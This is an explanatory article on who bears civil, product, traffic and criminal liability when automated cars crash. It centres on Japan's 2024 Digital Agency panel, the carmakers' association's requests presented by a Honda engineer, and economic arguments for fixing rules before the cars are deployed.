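# Who is legally responsible when an automated car crashes, and why manufacturers want the rules fixed in advance

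## Automated cars and the kinds of legal responsibility for a crash

An automated car is one that software can drive, for at least part of a journey, without anyone watching the road. Four bodies of law apply when one crashes: motor insurance law, product law, traffic law and criminal law. The legislators who wrote them mostly assumed that a human would be driving, which is no longer true everywhere. In December 2026, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that a fully driverless service had just opened on the Las Vegas Strip and that fleets of driverless taxis were growing on three continents.

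Only some countries have rewritten parts of their law to fit automated cars. Uncertainty about legal responsibility worries governments as well as companies. Taro Kono, then Japan's digital minister, opened an expert panel on the subject in December 2023 by complaining that nobody could predict who would be held responsible for an accident, or for what. The minutes are in the Digital Agency's *Study of Approaches to Social Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*.

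### Who has to watch the road

Engineers and regulators mostly describe automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, first published the scale in 2014 and last revised it in 2021 with the International Organization for Standardization. The important legal distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. Up to Level 2, a person must watch the road the whole time, but from Level 3 upwards nobody has to while the system is driving. According to the chart in SAE International's *SAE Update* (2022), a person using features at Level 2 or below is driving even with their feet off the pedals, whereas a person in the driver's seat is not driving when features at Level 3 or above are engaged.

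Level 1 features control either the steering or the speed, and Level 2 features control both. Lawyers and insurers often call this assisted driving. BMW's Motorway Assistant, a Level 2 feature, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance, but drivers must stay attentive and ready to step in, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* assigns roles by what the design expects of a person, whatever that person does, so a driver who stops paying attention is still the driver.

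At Level 3, the software does all of the driving under set conditions. The standard calls software at this level and above an automated driving system. The person behind the wheel may do something else but must take over when the system asks, a step known as the handover. Under the standard, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks. Honda leased out a Level 3 car in Japan in 2021, and Drive Pilot, from Mercedes-Benz, is also a Level 3 system. According to Mercedes-Benz, if the driver still does not respond to increasingly urgent prompts, Drive Pilot brakes the car to a standstill with the hazard lights on.

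A Level 4 system does not need such a person, because it can always bring the car to safety itself. The standard gives the example of a driverless vehicle that develops a fault in a city centre, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and summons help. Some Level 3 cars can pull over when a hard shoulder is free, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot do it every time. Japan changed its road traffic law in April 2023 to allow Level 4 services. One such service, a driverless bus, began running in August 2024 on private roads beside Haneda Airport, according to City-Yuwa's *2025 Global Guide to Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). A Level 5 system would do the same as Level 4, with no limits on where or when it can drive.

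According to the Digital Agency minutes, Imai, a criminal lawyer on the Japanese panel, suggested thinking of a Level 3 car as effectively Level 4 until the system asks for help, and as Level 2 or below once the human has taken over. A single trip can therefore involve two different legal situations.

The car usually moves from one to the other when it enters or leaves its operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the system is designed to work. Engineers call these the operational design domain, and they can be narrow. When the California DMV (2023), the state's motor vehicle agency, approved Drive Pilot, it allowed the system only on certain highways, in daylight and at no more than 40 mph. It excluded construction zones, flooded roads, heavy rain and heavy fog. A car that leaves the permitted conditions has to hand over control or stop. Because a feature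 may be switched off or unavailable on a given stretch of road, a level describes the feature and not the whole car, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* also points out, so "a Level 3 car" is shorthand for a car that is sometimes at Level 3.

These limits have hurt Level 3 commercially. BMW's version worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h and cost buyers €6,000. In February 2026 electrive reported that BMW was dropping it and that Mercedes had shelved Drive Pilot. In China, by contrast, the industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models in December 2025, one for speeds up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other for up to 80 km/h in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China grants first Level-3 autonomous driving vehicle permits* (2025). *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Volkswagen has since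 begun Level 3 tests in Hefei, China, and is aiming for deliveries in 2027.

Analysts at S&P Global (2026) say manufacturers keep the limits of the European systems narrow because they take on liability whenever Level 3 is active. This is plausible as a rough explanation of the companies' caution, but it is too imprecise to use as a statement of law because it does not specify which kind of liability they take on.

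### Four questions inside the word "liability"

People use "liability" for at least four kinds of legal responsibility after a crash. These differ in who brings the case, what they must prove and what happens to the loser. The details vary by country, but the outline is fairly consistent.

| Question | Who brings the case | What they must prove | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the victim | The injured person | That someone was careless or, in some systems, only that the car caused the harm | Payment, usually by an insurer |
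| Liability for a defective product | The injured person, or an insurer that has already paid | A defect, the harm, and a link between the two | Payment by the producer |
| Penalty for a traffic violation | Police or another public authority | That the driver broke a rule, whether or not anyone came to harm | Fine, penalty points, loss of licence |
| Punishment for death or injury | A prosecutor | That a particular person's carelessness, or something worse, caused the harm, to a high standard of proof | Prison or a fine, and a criminal record |

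A crash between two ordinary cars shows how the questions are related. Suppose Anna drives through a red light, hits Ben's car and breaks his leg.

Ben wants his medical bills and lost wages paid. Under fault liability, he has to show that Anna was careless, which the red light makes easy. Under strict liability, he need only show that her car injured him. Strict liability commonly falls on the car's keeper, meaning its owner or other holder, on the reasoning that whoever puts a dangerous machine on the road should pay for the harm it does. Either way, Ben is unlikely to depend on Anna's savings, because most countries require cars on the road to be insured for injuries to other people, and the insurer pays.

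If Anna had instead seen the light and braked, but her brakes had failed because a garage fitted them badly, her insurer would still have to pay Ben under strict liability. The insurer could then seek the money from the garage. This right to recover a payment from someone else who is responsible is called recourse. If the brakes were already faulty when they left the factory, Ben or the insurer could claim against their producer under product liability. In most systems, they would have to prove that the brakes were defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone at the factory was careless.

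The state's two questions apply to the original version, in which Anna simply ran the light. She could have expected a penalty for that even if she had missed Ben. Because she hurt him, a prosecutor may also charge her with causing injury by careless driving, if the country has such an offence. If Ben had died, the charge would be more serious. Insurance is of little help to her here, because an insurer can pay Ben on her behalf but cannot take on any licence points or prison sentence she receives.

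In an ordinary crash, Anna is the answer to three of the four questions, and the fourth, product liability, rarely comes up. People can use one word for all four because it nearly always refers to the same person.

### The same crash without a driver

The same crash could involve a Level 4 taxi instead of Anna's car. The taxi runs the red light and breaks the victim's leg, and the only person in it is a passenger in the back seat.

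Ben's claim for compensation may hardly change. If his country makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable, he can claim against the taxi's keeper, who has an insurer. Japan's transport ministry considers that its existing compensation statute covers deaths and injuries up to Level 4, as Sato, another member of the panel, pointed out in the Digital Agency minutes. The statute does not cover damaged property. In Britain, an Act of 2018 has the insurer compensate the victim directly, without proof that anyone was at fault. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official advisers on law reform, built their own proposals on that Act. Ben is worse off where he must prove carelessness, as in much of the United States, because there is no inattentive driver to blame and he has to find the carelessness somewhere inside a company.

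Under product liability, the producer is still the one responsible, but this kind of liability becomes far more important because a mistake by driving software may also be a defect. It can be hard to settle whether a particular mistake is one. Sato warned the panel that a system might meet the official safety standards and still count as defective.

When an automated car runs a red light, there is no driver to fine and no licence to take away. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart proposed that a regulator should instead deal with the company that had obtained approval for the system. Their first consultation paper, in 2018, said the regulator could use improvement notices, fines and, where necessary, withdrawal of the approval. Parliament passed an Act broadly along these lines in 2024.

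Automation can also leave criminal law without a driver to punish, and a replacement is harder to find. In Japan, only a driver can commit the offence of negligent driving causing death or injury, but there is a separate offence of professional negligence causing death or injury. Imai told the panel that someone who remotely supervises a Level 4 vehicle does not currently count as a driver. A prosecutor would therefore have to use the professional negligence offence, and show both what the supervisor should have done and that failing to do it caused the harm. Sato expected real cases of fault among such staff to be extremely rare. There might then be no one to punish for some deaths, which would be hard to explain to bereaved families.

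All of this assumes Level 4. At Level 2 none of the four answers changes, because the human is still the driver. At Level 3 the answers depend on whether the car or the person was driving at the moment of the crash, and someone has to establish which. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart created a role for the human in this position, the "user-in-charge". In the glossary of their 2022 report, they describe someone who is not responsible for the driving while the system is on but must be fit to drive. That person also keeps some of a driver's other duties, such as insuring the vehicle, securing its load and reporting accidents.

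### Who could be responsible

With Anna gone, at least eight parties could be responsible: the keeper, the passenger, the service operator, the manufacturer, the developer, the remote assistant, the maintenance firm and the road authority. Who is responsible depends largely on why the taxi ran the light.

If the software mistook a red signal for a green one, the developer, the company that made the automated driving system, may be responsible. If the software was right but the brakes did not respond, the fault may lie with the car's manufacturer, which may be a different company. If a workshop replaced the windscreen and left a camera slightly misaligned, the maintenance firm may be responsible. If a branch hid the signal or the signal was broken, the road authority should have dealt with it.

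People at a distance may also have played a part. A remote assistant advises a car that has met something it cannot resolve, but the car keeps doing the driving, whereas a remote driver steers and brakes from elsewhere. The 2021 revision of the SAE scale added the two as separate terms, and the chair of the SAE committee counted this among the more important changes in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). The difference could decide a case, since a remote driver looks much more like Anna than a remote assistant does.

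The service operator is the company that runs the taxis. The standard, in the text from iTeh Standards, lists many jobs that such a company may do, including checking that each vehicle is ready, sending it out, arranging remote help and repairs, and dealing with the police and rescue services. An operator that sent out a taxi with a known fault would be an obvious company for Ben's lawyers to sue.

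The last two parties, the keeper and the passenger, usually play no part in causing the crash. A keeper under strict liability must still pay compensation, whether the fault was in the software or the signal. A passenger will normally owe nothing, but might if they opened a door into a cyclist's path.

Several of these parties can be responsible at once, and there may be others. Imai's version of the list for the panel included the firms that sell the vehicles and those that supply their telecommunications. One company can also hold several roles. A taxi firm that writes its own software, owns and services its fleet and employs the remote staff is the developer, keeper, service operator, maintenance firm and employer of the remote assistant, so Ben knows which company to write to. With a privately owned Level 4 car, the roles would be divided among the customer, a garage the customer chooses,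 the carmaker and perhaps a separate developer, and each would have reason to blame the others after a crash.

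## What Honda and other manufacturers have asked for

When several companies could be responsible for the same crash, each has reason to want its share settled before the car goes on sale. Japan's manufacturers made that request to the Digital Agency's panel at its third meeting, on 27 February 2024. Their speaker, Kunimichi Hatano, works for Honda but spoke as head of the automated driving task force at the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA), the industry's trade body, so the requests below are the association's. Honda sent its own speaker, a chief engineer named Kuki, to the fifth meeting that April, according to the Digital Agency's *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第5回)議事録* (2024). He spoke about the data that cars record, which the section after next covers.

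*自動運転車が関与する交通事故の責任議論に対する自工会の考察* (Hatano, 2024), a set of nine slides, presents the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's (JAMA) view of who should be responsible for crashes. The minutes, Digital Agency's *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第3回)議事録* (2024), include Hatano's commentary and the panel's replies. JAMA wanted to know which crashes a manufacturer has to prevent, how it can prove that it has done enough, and what happens legally when someone is hurt anyway. Neither document contains a request for immunity from prosecution.

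### Choosing where the car may drive

Hatano began by describing how companies prepare a driverless service. A company first chooses the area it would like to serve, which will contain hazards that its system cannot foresee or avoid. The area where the system can obey the traffic rules and drive safely is normally smaller. The company can close the gap by dropping difficult roads or improving the system. It can also ask others for new traffic lights, right-turn lanes or guard rails, or reach an understanding with local people that they will follow the traffic rules. It opens the service only after several rounds of trials, the last of them without anyone driving.

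JAMA describes this as a joint safety effort by vehicles, people and infrastructure. This is sensible engineering, but it also spreads responsibility. If a company opens a route because the signals there are reliable and pedestrians use the crossing, it will want the road authority or the pedestrian to answer for a crash when the signals fail or the pedestrian crosses elsewhere. In the slides, Hatano made a clear boundary of responsibility a precondition for relying on roadside systems, and asked what responsibility pedestrians and cyclists should bear, given their role. In return, he accepted that companies must tell passengers and local people what the system cannot do.

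A road authority can agree to such an arrangement, but most pedestrians have not, and a small child cannot. In a related reply, Inadani, a panel member, said that when someone runs into the road, who should have managed the risk may depend on whether that person is a child or an adult.

### JAMA's classes of accident

Under the transport ministry's 2018 safety guideline, an automated driving system must not cause any injury accident that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable within its operating conditions. JAMA turned this requirement into two questions. Could the company have foreseen this kind of accident? If so, could the car have avoided it?

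| Class of accident | JAMA's examples | What JAMA says should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and avoidable | An undetected sensor fault, a faulty map, a badly calculated path, a failure in steering or brakes | Manufacturers must design and build the car so that it does not crash |
| Foreseeable but unavoidable | A pedestrian steps out too close to the car, an oncoming car swerves into its lane, an attacker falsifies a speed limit | Society should settle in advance what it will accept |
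| Unforeseeable | A natural disaster destroys the road, an object falls out of nowhere | Those involved should agree beforehand how to handle the aftermath |

An unforeseeable event that the car manages to avoid does not lead to a crash, so JAMA had no need to discuss it.

Manufacturers accept that crashes in the top row should not happen. The assumption in the slides is that the manufacturer will find and deal with a fault before it causes a crash. But in the meeting, Hatano said that the manufacturer or whoever was using or operating the vehicle would do so. That wording includes the operator of a driverless taxi service, which might then share the blame for a worn sensor that nobody noticed.

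JAMA worried most about the middle row, whose boundary is less fixed than it looks in the table. For example, a car might take half a second to react and then brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. Its stopping distance is its speed multiplied by the reaction time, plus the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate. At 50 km/h it needs about 21 metres to stop, so it will hit a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead. At 30 km/h it needs about 9 metres and stops in time. Whether the crash is avoidable depends on a speed that somebody chose. A company that wants to call a crash unavoidable therefore has to justify how the car was driving before the pedestrian appeared, as a human driver would.

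Hatano grouped cyberattacks with pedestrians because companies can foresee that attacks will happen but cannot prepare for every one. The grouping is awkward because resistance to attack depends partly on how much a company spends on security, whereas physics determines braking distance. Kozuka, who chaired the panel, thought manufacturers were struggling to work out how severe an attack they had to prepare for, and that they would need some consensus before development could move forward.

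Another member, Nishinari, liked the scheme but thought the hardest part would be deciding which category a crash belonged in, because a skilful attacker can make an attack look like a mechanical failure. He mentioned a recent demonstration in which special electromagnetic waves made objects invisible to lidar, the laser sensor that many automated cars use to see. Investigators who did not know about such an attack might blame the sensor and put the crash in the top row instead of the middle one, so the manufacturer would have to pay.

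### The requests

JAMA's main technical request was a finite list of the accidents a manufacturer must reasonably foresee, with common test methods and a clear standard for passing. A manufacturer cannot show its car is safe against an endless list.

Hatano said the industry already had a suitable method, and the slides cite an international standard for it, ISO 34502. Engineers first describe a traffic situation in general terms, such as another car cutting in ahead. They then use data from real traffic to set foreseeable ranges for values such as the speeds of both cars and the gap between them. They select particular cases from those ranges to test, and judge whether the system avoids the crashes it should, which may involve comparing it with human drivers. The industry lacked agreement from the authorities on how to apply this method to a real service. If a regulator accepted the ranges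 and the pass mark, it would in effect be deciding in advance which crashes the car has to avoid.

JAMA wanted criteria for what society will accept when an accident is foreseeable but the car cannot avoid it. The slides suggest these could be numerical, since one can estimate how often pedestrians step out too late. Unforeseeable accidents cannot be estimated this way, so JAMA asked only for talks on what should happen after them. Hatano did not propose an acceptable number of deaths, but said a full discussion would also have to cover how everyone on the road obeys the rules and whether criminal responsibility is appropriate.

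The main legal request concerned criminal responsibility. Hatano traced the events that lead up to a crash. A manufacturer designs and builds a car, and the transport ministry approves it. A driver then gets a licence and drives it, or a transport business trains staff, inspects its vehicles and files its plans with the authorities. When a human was driving, he said, responsibility has usually stayed with the people operating the car. If the authorities intend to pursue different people because software was driving, he wanted them to first establish what the difference is and its legal basis.

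He was particularly concerned about whether a manufacturer that had built a reasonably safe car, obtained its approval properly and sold it should also be held responsible for accidents that nobody expected. He also asked how far the responsibility of transport businesses extends.

In its closing slide, JAMA asked the panel to identify everyone who might be responsible, including the state bodies that examine and approve the vehicles.

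People on the panel had been calling ideas like these "exemption", and Kozuka objected that they meant different things by it. Some meant waiving a liability that would otherwise exist. Others meant a rule making clear that no liability arises in certain cases, or a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges. JAMA asked for clear rules about where liability arises. Goto, another member, similarly thought manufacturers mainly wanted to know whether their staff would be committing the offence of professional negligence causing death or injury.

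### Objections from the panel

Inadani offered a reason for shifting responsibility from the driver to the developer. When a manufacturer delivers an ordinary car that meets the safety requirements, its dangers are low enough for a driver to manage, and managing them becomes the driver's job. The owner of a driverless car has hardly any control over how it drives. Any danger left in the software at release is still there on the road, and only the developer can reduce it. This answers Hatano's demand for a justification fairly well, at least in principle, but it does not settle how much danger the developer may leave in, which is the question behind JAMA's request for a pass mark.

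Sato had warned at the first meeting that a system could meet the standards and still be defective. He later questioned how much a company could dismiss as unforeseeable. He accepted that a car may be unable to avoid someone who suddenly runs out. But people also hurry across roads where crossing is forbidden, looking both ways, and some fall asleep on the road at night. Although these people are breaking the rules, a company can expect its cars to encounter them. Sato suggested reviewing past court rulings to see what drivers are legally required to foresee.

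Goto thought there was less disagreement than the discussion suggested. In his view, the offence of professional negligence does not apply to results that nobody could avoid, and normally not to those that were hard to foresee. That leaves the top row of JAMA's table, which covers crashes a manufacturer should have prevented. If a hidden software error comes to light only because it causes an accident, Goto would not call that first accident negligence, provided the car met the official standards and the manufacturer had a proper process for catching such errors. Once the manufacturer knows about the error, it may be able to correct it with an online update, and failing to do so in good time could well be negligent. He saw no need for new legislation on this point and thought restating existing court decisions might be enough.

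That would give manufacturers much of what they wanted, but only if courts agree with him. Yoshikai, also on the panel, was less worried about prosecution. He said prosecutors depend on expert evidence, and that a company that can show it worked to the normal standard of its industry should have little to fear. Bereaved families strongly objected to anything resembling immunity. A later section covers their objections and the prosecutors' side of the argument.

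### What the panel recommended

The panel held six meetings and issued its final report on 31 May 2024. It was asked to find rules that would bring automated cars into use responsibly and compensate victims fully. The Digital Agency's *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ報告書* (2024) covers accidents at Levels 4 and 5. At Level 3, it covers accidents that happen before the deadline for the person to take over driving has passed, or when the person could not possibly have responded.

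Its recommendations are mostly instructions to ministries to work out details. They were to finish the short-term items in about a year.

| Subject | First step | Further step |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | State more concretely what a system must do, at least in words | Consider putting the requirements into numbers, and update them as evidence comes in |
| Crash investigation | Consider requiring companies with an approved system to cooperate | Work towards an independent investigating body |
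| Data on crashes and near misses | Design a system for collecting, analysing and sharing the data | Choose the data to collect, using results from trials |
| Compensation for injuries | Re-examine the keeper's liability at Levels 3 and 4 before robotaxis arrive | Examine privately owned Level 5 cars |

The panel also wanted ministries to look for traffic rules that would be hard for software to follow, and to consider clearer signs and signals or changes to the law. It asked for further work on fraud in vehicle approvals, damage to property and how product liability applies to software.

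JAMA got more of what it asked for on safety standards than on other matters. The report, citing Hatano, says that manufacturers want to know what satisfies the existing requirements, and it gives four principles for making those requirements more concrete. First, an automated car should obey traffic law. Second, it should cause no accidents as long as everyone else obeys the law too. Third, when others break the law, the car should still avoid accidents as far as it can. Fourth, when it cannot avoid an accident, it should reduce the harm. The third principle suggests that a manufacturer could not escape responsibility simply by pointing to somebody else's violation.

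Putting such principles into numbers will be difficult, because courts have not held human drivers to a single standard. A car turning right in Japan crosses the path of oncoming traffic. According to the report, courts have expected the turning driver to allow for an oncoming car going anywhere from 10 to 40 km/h too fast. On a road with a 60 km/h limit, a car going 10 km/h too fast covers about 97 metres in five seconds, and one going 40 km/h too fast covers about 139 metres. A programmer has to choose a figure for what a human driver judges by eye, and a cautious figure could leave the car waiting at the junction for a long time.

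Meeting the standards would give a manufacturer some protection, but no guarantee. The report expects that a system that meets them will in principle be treated as having been unable to foresee or avoid the accident, and that those deciding administrative, criminal or civil responsibility will give this proper weight. They may still decide otherwise if technology has advanced or the rest of the industry does better. The fault might then lie with the manufacturer for not improving the system, or with the transport ministry for not updating the standard. The second possibility is close to what JAMA asked for when it wanted the approving bodies on the list.

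This protection may also never become law. The Digital Agency's *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方について* (2024) summarised the goals that August and called for the design "or operation" of a system in which authorities take compliance into account. Prosecutors and regulators could meet that goal by changing how they exercise their existing powers, which would be quicker than legislation but easier to reverse.

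JAMA's two questions also appear in the report's account of criminal negligence, under which there is no criminal liability if nobody could have foreseen the accident in concrete terms or nobody could have avoided it. This is already the law, so it gives manufacturers no special concession. The report adds that a human driver has only a moment to foresee an accident, while engineers designing a driving program have months or years and can imagine far more ways for things to go wrong. This weakens JAMA's scheme considerably, because few accidents may count as unforeseeable, at least if courts ask what the engineers could have thought of while designing the program.

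The association also contributed to the work on data. At the last meeting, Hatano presented a study of near misses, which appears in the Digital Agency's *Study of Social Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in the AI Era* (2024). He suggested defining in advance which events should make a car start recording, such as sudden braking when the vehicle ahead slows down, and which measurements it should save. If many cars brake hard at the same pedestrian crossing, the records could support a decision to install traffic lights there. The final report included both the method and the crossing example.

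### An international test standard

An international agreement has since met part of JAMA's technical request. In June 2026, the United Nations forum that sets common vehicle regulations agreed on a standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which should take effect around January 2027, according to *レベル３、４自動運転に関する国際基準*, a summary by Japan's transport ministry. Japan proposed the standard's benchmark, which requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

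A manufacturer will have to give the authorities a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe, and show that its organisation can manage safety. The process includes testing in simulation, on test tracks and in real traffic. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring it, correct problems and report accidents and faults to the authorities.

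The standard gives manufacturers a shared procedure and benchmark, a good deal more than they had in 2024. But it is less precise than a pass mark. Two experts could disagree about whether a competent and careful driver would have seen Sato's sleeper on a dark road, just as courts have disagreed about speeding cars at junctions. Approval under a technical standard also does not determine who must pay or whom a prosecutor may charge.

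### Honda's own plans

Honda had a commercial interest in these questions because it planned to bring driverless taxis to Tokyo in 2026 with two established taxi companies, Kokusai Motorcars and Teito Motor Transportation. CBT News' *Honda to launch self-driving taxis in Japan by 2026*, drawing on a Nikkei Asia report, said the three companies were also pressing the government to change its regulations. Honda would supply the vehicles and technology, and the taxi companies would continue to run the services.

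The boundary between manufacturer and operator mattered because of that division of work. Under Honda's plan, if a passenger were injured, Honda could end up in a dispute with its own customer over whether bad software or poor maintenance was the cause. The panel also had robotaxis in mind when it set its timetable, and wanted the keeper's liability re-examined before their expected arrival in early 2026.

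Honda had been developing the taxis with General Motors, the project's main foreign partner, and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, which put the planned Tokyo launch in serious doubt.

For cars that people buy, Honda's nearer-term plan keeps the driver responsible. In May 2025 it said that from about 2027 it would fit its main hybrid and electric models with a new system that assists the driver for the whole journey, on both motorways and ordinary roads. Honda had also intended to offer driving without supervision on its 0 Series of electric cars. In March 2026, Honda (2026) announced losses from a reassessment of its electric-car strategy, so its plans for the cars meant to carry these systems may change.

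### Promises to accept liability

Some manufacturers have tried to reassure buyers without waiting for legislation. In October 2015 Håkan Samuelsson, chief executive of Volvo Cars, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, though it had no car with such a mode on sale at the time.

A public statement like this is not normally a contract with the people a car might injure, so if Volvo declined to pay, a victim would usually have to rely on ordinary compensation law. A buyer would be in a stronger position if the promise appeared in the sales contract or warranty, and in many countries consumer law can also hold a company to its advertising. Even then, "full liability" leaves unclear whether Volvo would pay for the accidents that worried JAMA, such as the one in which a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. Product liability would usually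 require a defect, so the promise adds most when the car had no defect, which is also when a company has most reason to refuse.

Mercedes-Benz attracted similar attention in 2022, when press reports said it would accept legal responsibility while its Drive Pilot system was driving. Again, owners would gain most if the company agreed to pay for crashes even when the car had no defect, or to pay first and argue about defects later. As with any Level 3 system, a claim could depend on what the car recorded in the seconds before the crash.

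In July 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD made a narrower, more practical offer to cover losses caused by its automated parking feature in China. Owners could claim through BYD's after-sales service instead of their insurer, so the claim wouldn't raise their premiums. Parking happens at low speed, and most mishaps damage bodywork rather than people, so BYD could estimate the cost of its promise much more easily than a company promising to pay for every motorway crash. How far owners could enforce the promise would depend on its terms, and an injured bystander might still need to claim under ordinary law.

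Such offers cannot resolve the criminal questions that Hatano raised in Tokyo, because no company can promise that prosecutors will not charge an owner or an engineer.

Tesla has taken a different position on the assisted-driving feature it sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Its instructions require the driver to watch the road and remain responsible for the car, which is consistent with Level 2. But if the feature is defective, a court may also hold Tesla liable under product liability law, whatever the driver agreed to when buying the car.

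## Whether responsibility should be fixed before deployment

People who want responsibility settled before automated cars go on general sale, whether they build cars or run ministries, mostly rely on some version of this argument:

1. A company cannot price a car, or buy insurance for it, unless it knows which crashes it will have to pay for.
2. A developer copies each design choice into every car, so one wrong guess about the law affects the whole fleet.
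3. Fear of open-ended liability keeps companies out of the market, and if automated cars are safer than human drivers, people die in the meantime.
4. So legislators should say who is responsible before the cars arrive.

All three premises contain some truth, but each is weaker than it sounds, and they do not all support the same kind of law.

### Pricing an unknown liability

A company starting a driverless taxi service cannot know how many people its cars will injure. Insurers routinely cover that kind of uncertainty, but uncertainty about the law is harder to insure. Suppose the company expects ten serious injuries a year, each costing $1 million, and its lawyers see an even chance that courts will make it pay for all of them or none. Its expected bill is $5 million, but the actual bill will be either $10 million or nothing, because all ten cases depend on the same legal question. An insurer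 can still quote a price, but it will want more than $5 million for taking on that risk. Legal uncertainty therefore makes insurance more expensive, though not necessarily unavailable.

American fleet operators carry multimillion-dollar insurance, and California, Nevada and Arizona require more than $5 million of it for driverless testing, according to *Self-Driving Vehicles*, an advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*, committee chair Ted Cruz said in February 2026 that the insurer Lemonade charges less for vehicles using "full self-driving mode". If he meant Tesla's feature, the person insured is still a human driver. The discount would then suggest that insurers can price how well software drives, but not that they can price a manufacturer's liability.

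Large companies cope with the extra cost more easily than small ones. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, could pay a $10 million bill itself, whereas a start-up might have to close. Insurance cannot spare anyone a prison sentence, so the premise still applies fully in criminal law.

### One design in every car

Shared software creates its own insurance problem. If 100,000 cars each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 million injury in a given year, and the crashes are independent, as they roughly are with human drivers, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely see more than 20. If instead all the cars run the same software, and each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that an undiscovered fault will make 1,000 of them crash, the average is still ten claims a year. But in most years there are none, and in a bad year the insurer owes $1 billion. A liability statute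 could settle who has to pay or limit how much they owe, but it would make the fault less likely only if it gave someone a reason to look for it.

When a developer chooses how large a gap its software needs before turning across traffic, that number goes into every car running the software. A clear legal answer about what gap is acceptable would be very useful to engineers trying to obey the law, but a bad answer would also be built into every car.

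Because many automated cars run the same software, a single court judgment can have much of the effect of a rule, if it comes soon enough. When a court finds the software defective, the developer may be able to correct every car with an update, whereas finding one human driver careless doesn't change how millions of others drive. But litigation over a serious crash can take years, and the fleet may keep using the old design until the case ends.

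### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow gave the standard economic account of this choice. He classified laws by when they get their content. A rule gets its content before anyone acts, whereas a standard gets it afterwards, when a court decides a case. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. For automated cars, a rule might require a car travelling at 50 km/h to avoid any pedestrian who steps out at least 25 metres ahead. A standard might require the car to drive as well as a competent and careful driver.

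Under either a rule or a standard, somebody has to work out what safe driving requires. Officials writing a rule do this once, at considerable expense, while a standard leaves every company to guess beforehand and every court to investigate afterwards. If a good rule costs $20 million to write and saves $200,000 in expert evidence and legal argument in each dispute, it pays for itself after 100 disputes. Disputes about pedestrians stepping into the road will reach that number long before disputes about objects falling unexpectedly onto it.

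Rules can also give the wrong result in particular cases. Under the 25-metre rule, a car that slid on ice nobody could have detected would be at fault. A car with better brakes that could have stopped in 15 metres, but didn't, would escape blame. Lawyers call such rules over- and underinclusive, and Kaplow counted these errors among the disadvantages of deciding early.

Kaplow also distinguished the timing of a law from its level of detail. "The manufacturer pays for every injury that happens while its system is driving" is a very short rule. It settles who pays but leaves open how well the car must drive. Legislators can therefore fix responsibility for payment early and let the safety requirements develop. Britain's 2018 Act did roughly this. It makes the insurer pay the victim, then leaves the insurer to recover the money under ordinary law, where a court may have to decide whether a product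 was defective. This gives Ben, the victim in the earlier example, a good idea of where his money will come from. It gives manufacturers, on whose behalf JAMA was asking, much less certainty.

### Who can prevent the crash most cheaply

Legislators who fix responsibility early need some basis for choosing who bears it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. On this view, the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best placed to compare the two costs and act on the comparison, even if that party did nothing wrong.

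Suppose a manufacturer plans to sell 100,000 automated cars. Adding a thermal camera, which helps the software detect people in the dark, would cost $300 per car, or $30 million in all. Over the cars' lifetime, the cameras would prevent 40 injuries costing $1 million each, for a net gain to society of $10 million. If buyers will not pay extra for the camera, the manufacturer's decision depends on how much of the $40 million in injury costs it would otherwise bear.

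| Manufacturer's share of the loss | What it saves by fitting the cameras | What the cameras cost | Does it fit them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $40 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Half | $20 million | $30 million | No |
| None | Nothing | $30 million | No |

The manufacturer fits the cameras when its share of the loss, multiplied by $40 million, exceeds $30 million, so it must bear more than three quarters of the loss. If each camera cost $150 instead, half would be enough.

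Legal uncertainty can have the same effect as partial responsibility. A manufacturer with an even chance of paying for everything or nothing expects the cameras to save it $20 million, just as if it were sure of paying half. It therefore leaves them out unless it is worried enough about the possible $40 million bill. Perhaps the best argument for fixing responsibility early is that doubt about whether manufacturers will pay weakens their reason to make cars safer. Certainty alone is not enough, though, because a manufacturer that is certain to pay nothing has no reason in this example to fit the cameras.

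Other pressures can change the result. If keepers bear the loss, their insurers expect to pay $400 more for each car without the camera, so they could charge $400 less to insure a car that has one. Buyers would then have good reason to pay $300 for the camera, provided insurers can tell which models are safer. Fault liability might also work. A court could find a manufacturer careless for leaving out cameras that would cost $30 million and prevent $40 million in losses, and a manufacturer that expected such a judgment would fit them. But the court would first have to learn that the camera existed and what it would have prevented.

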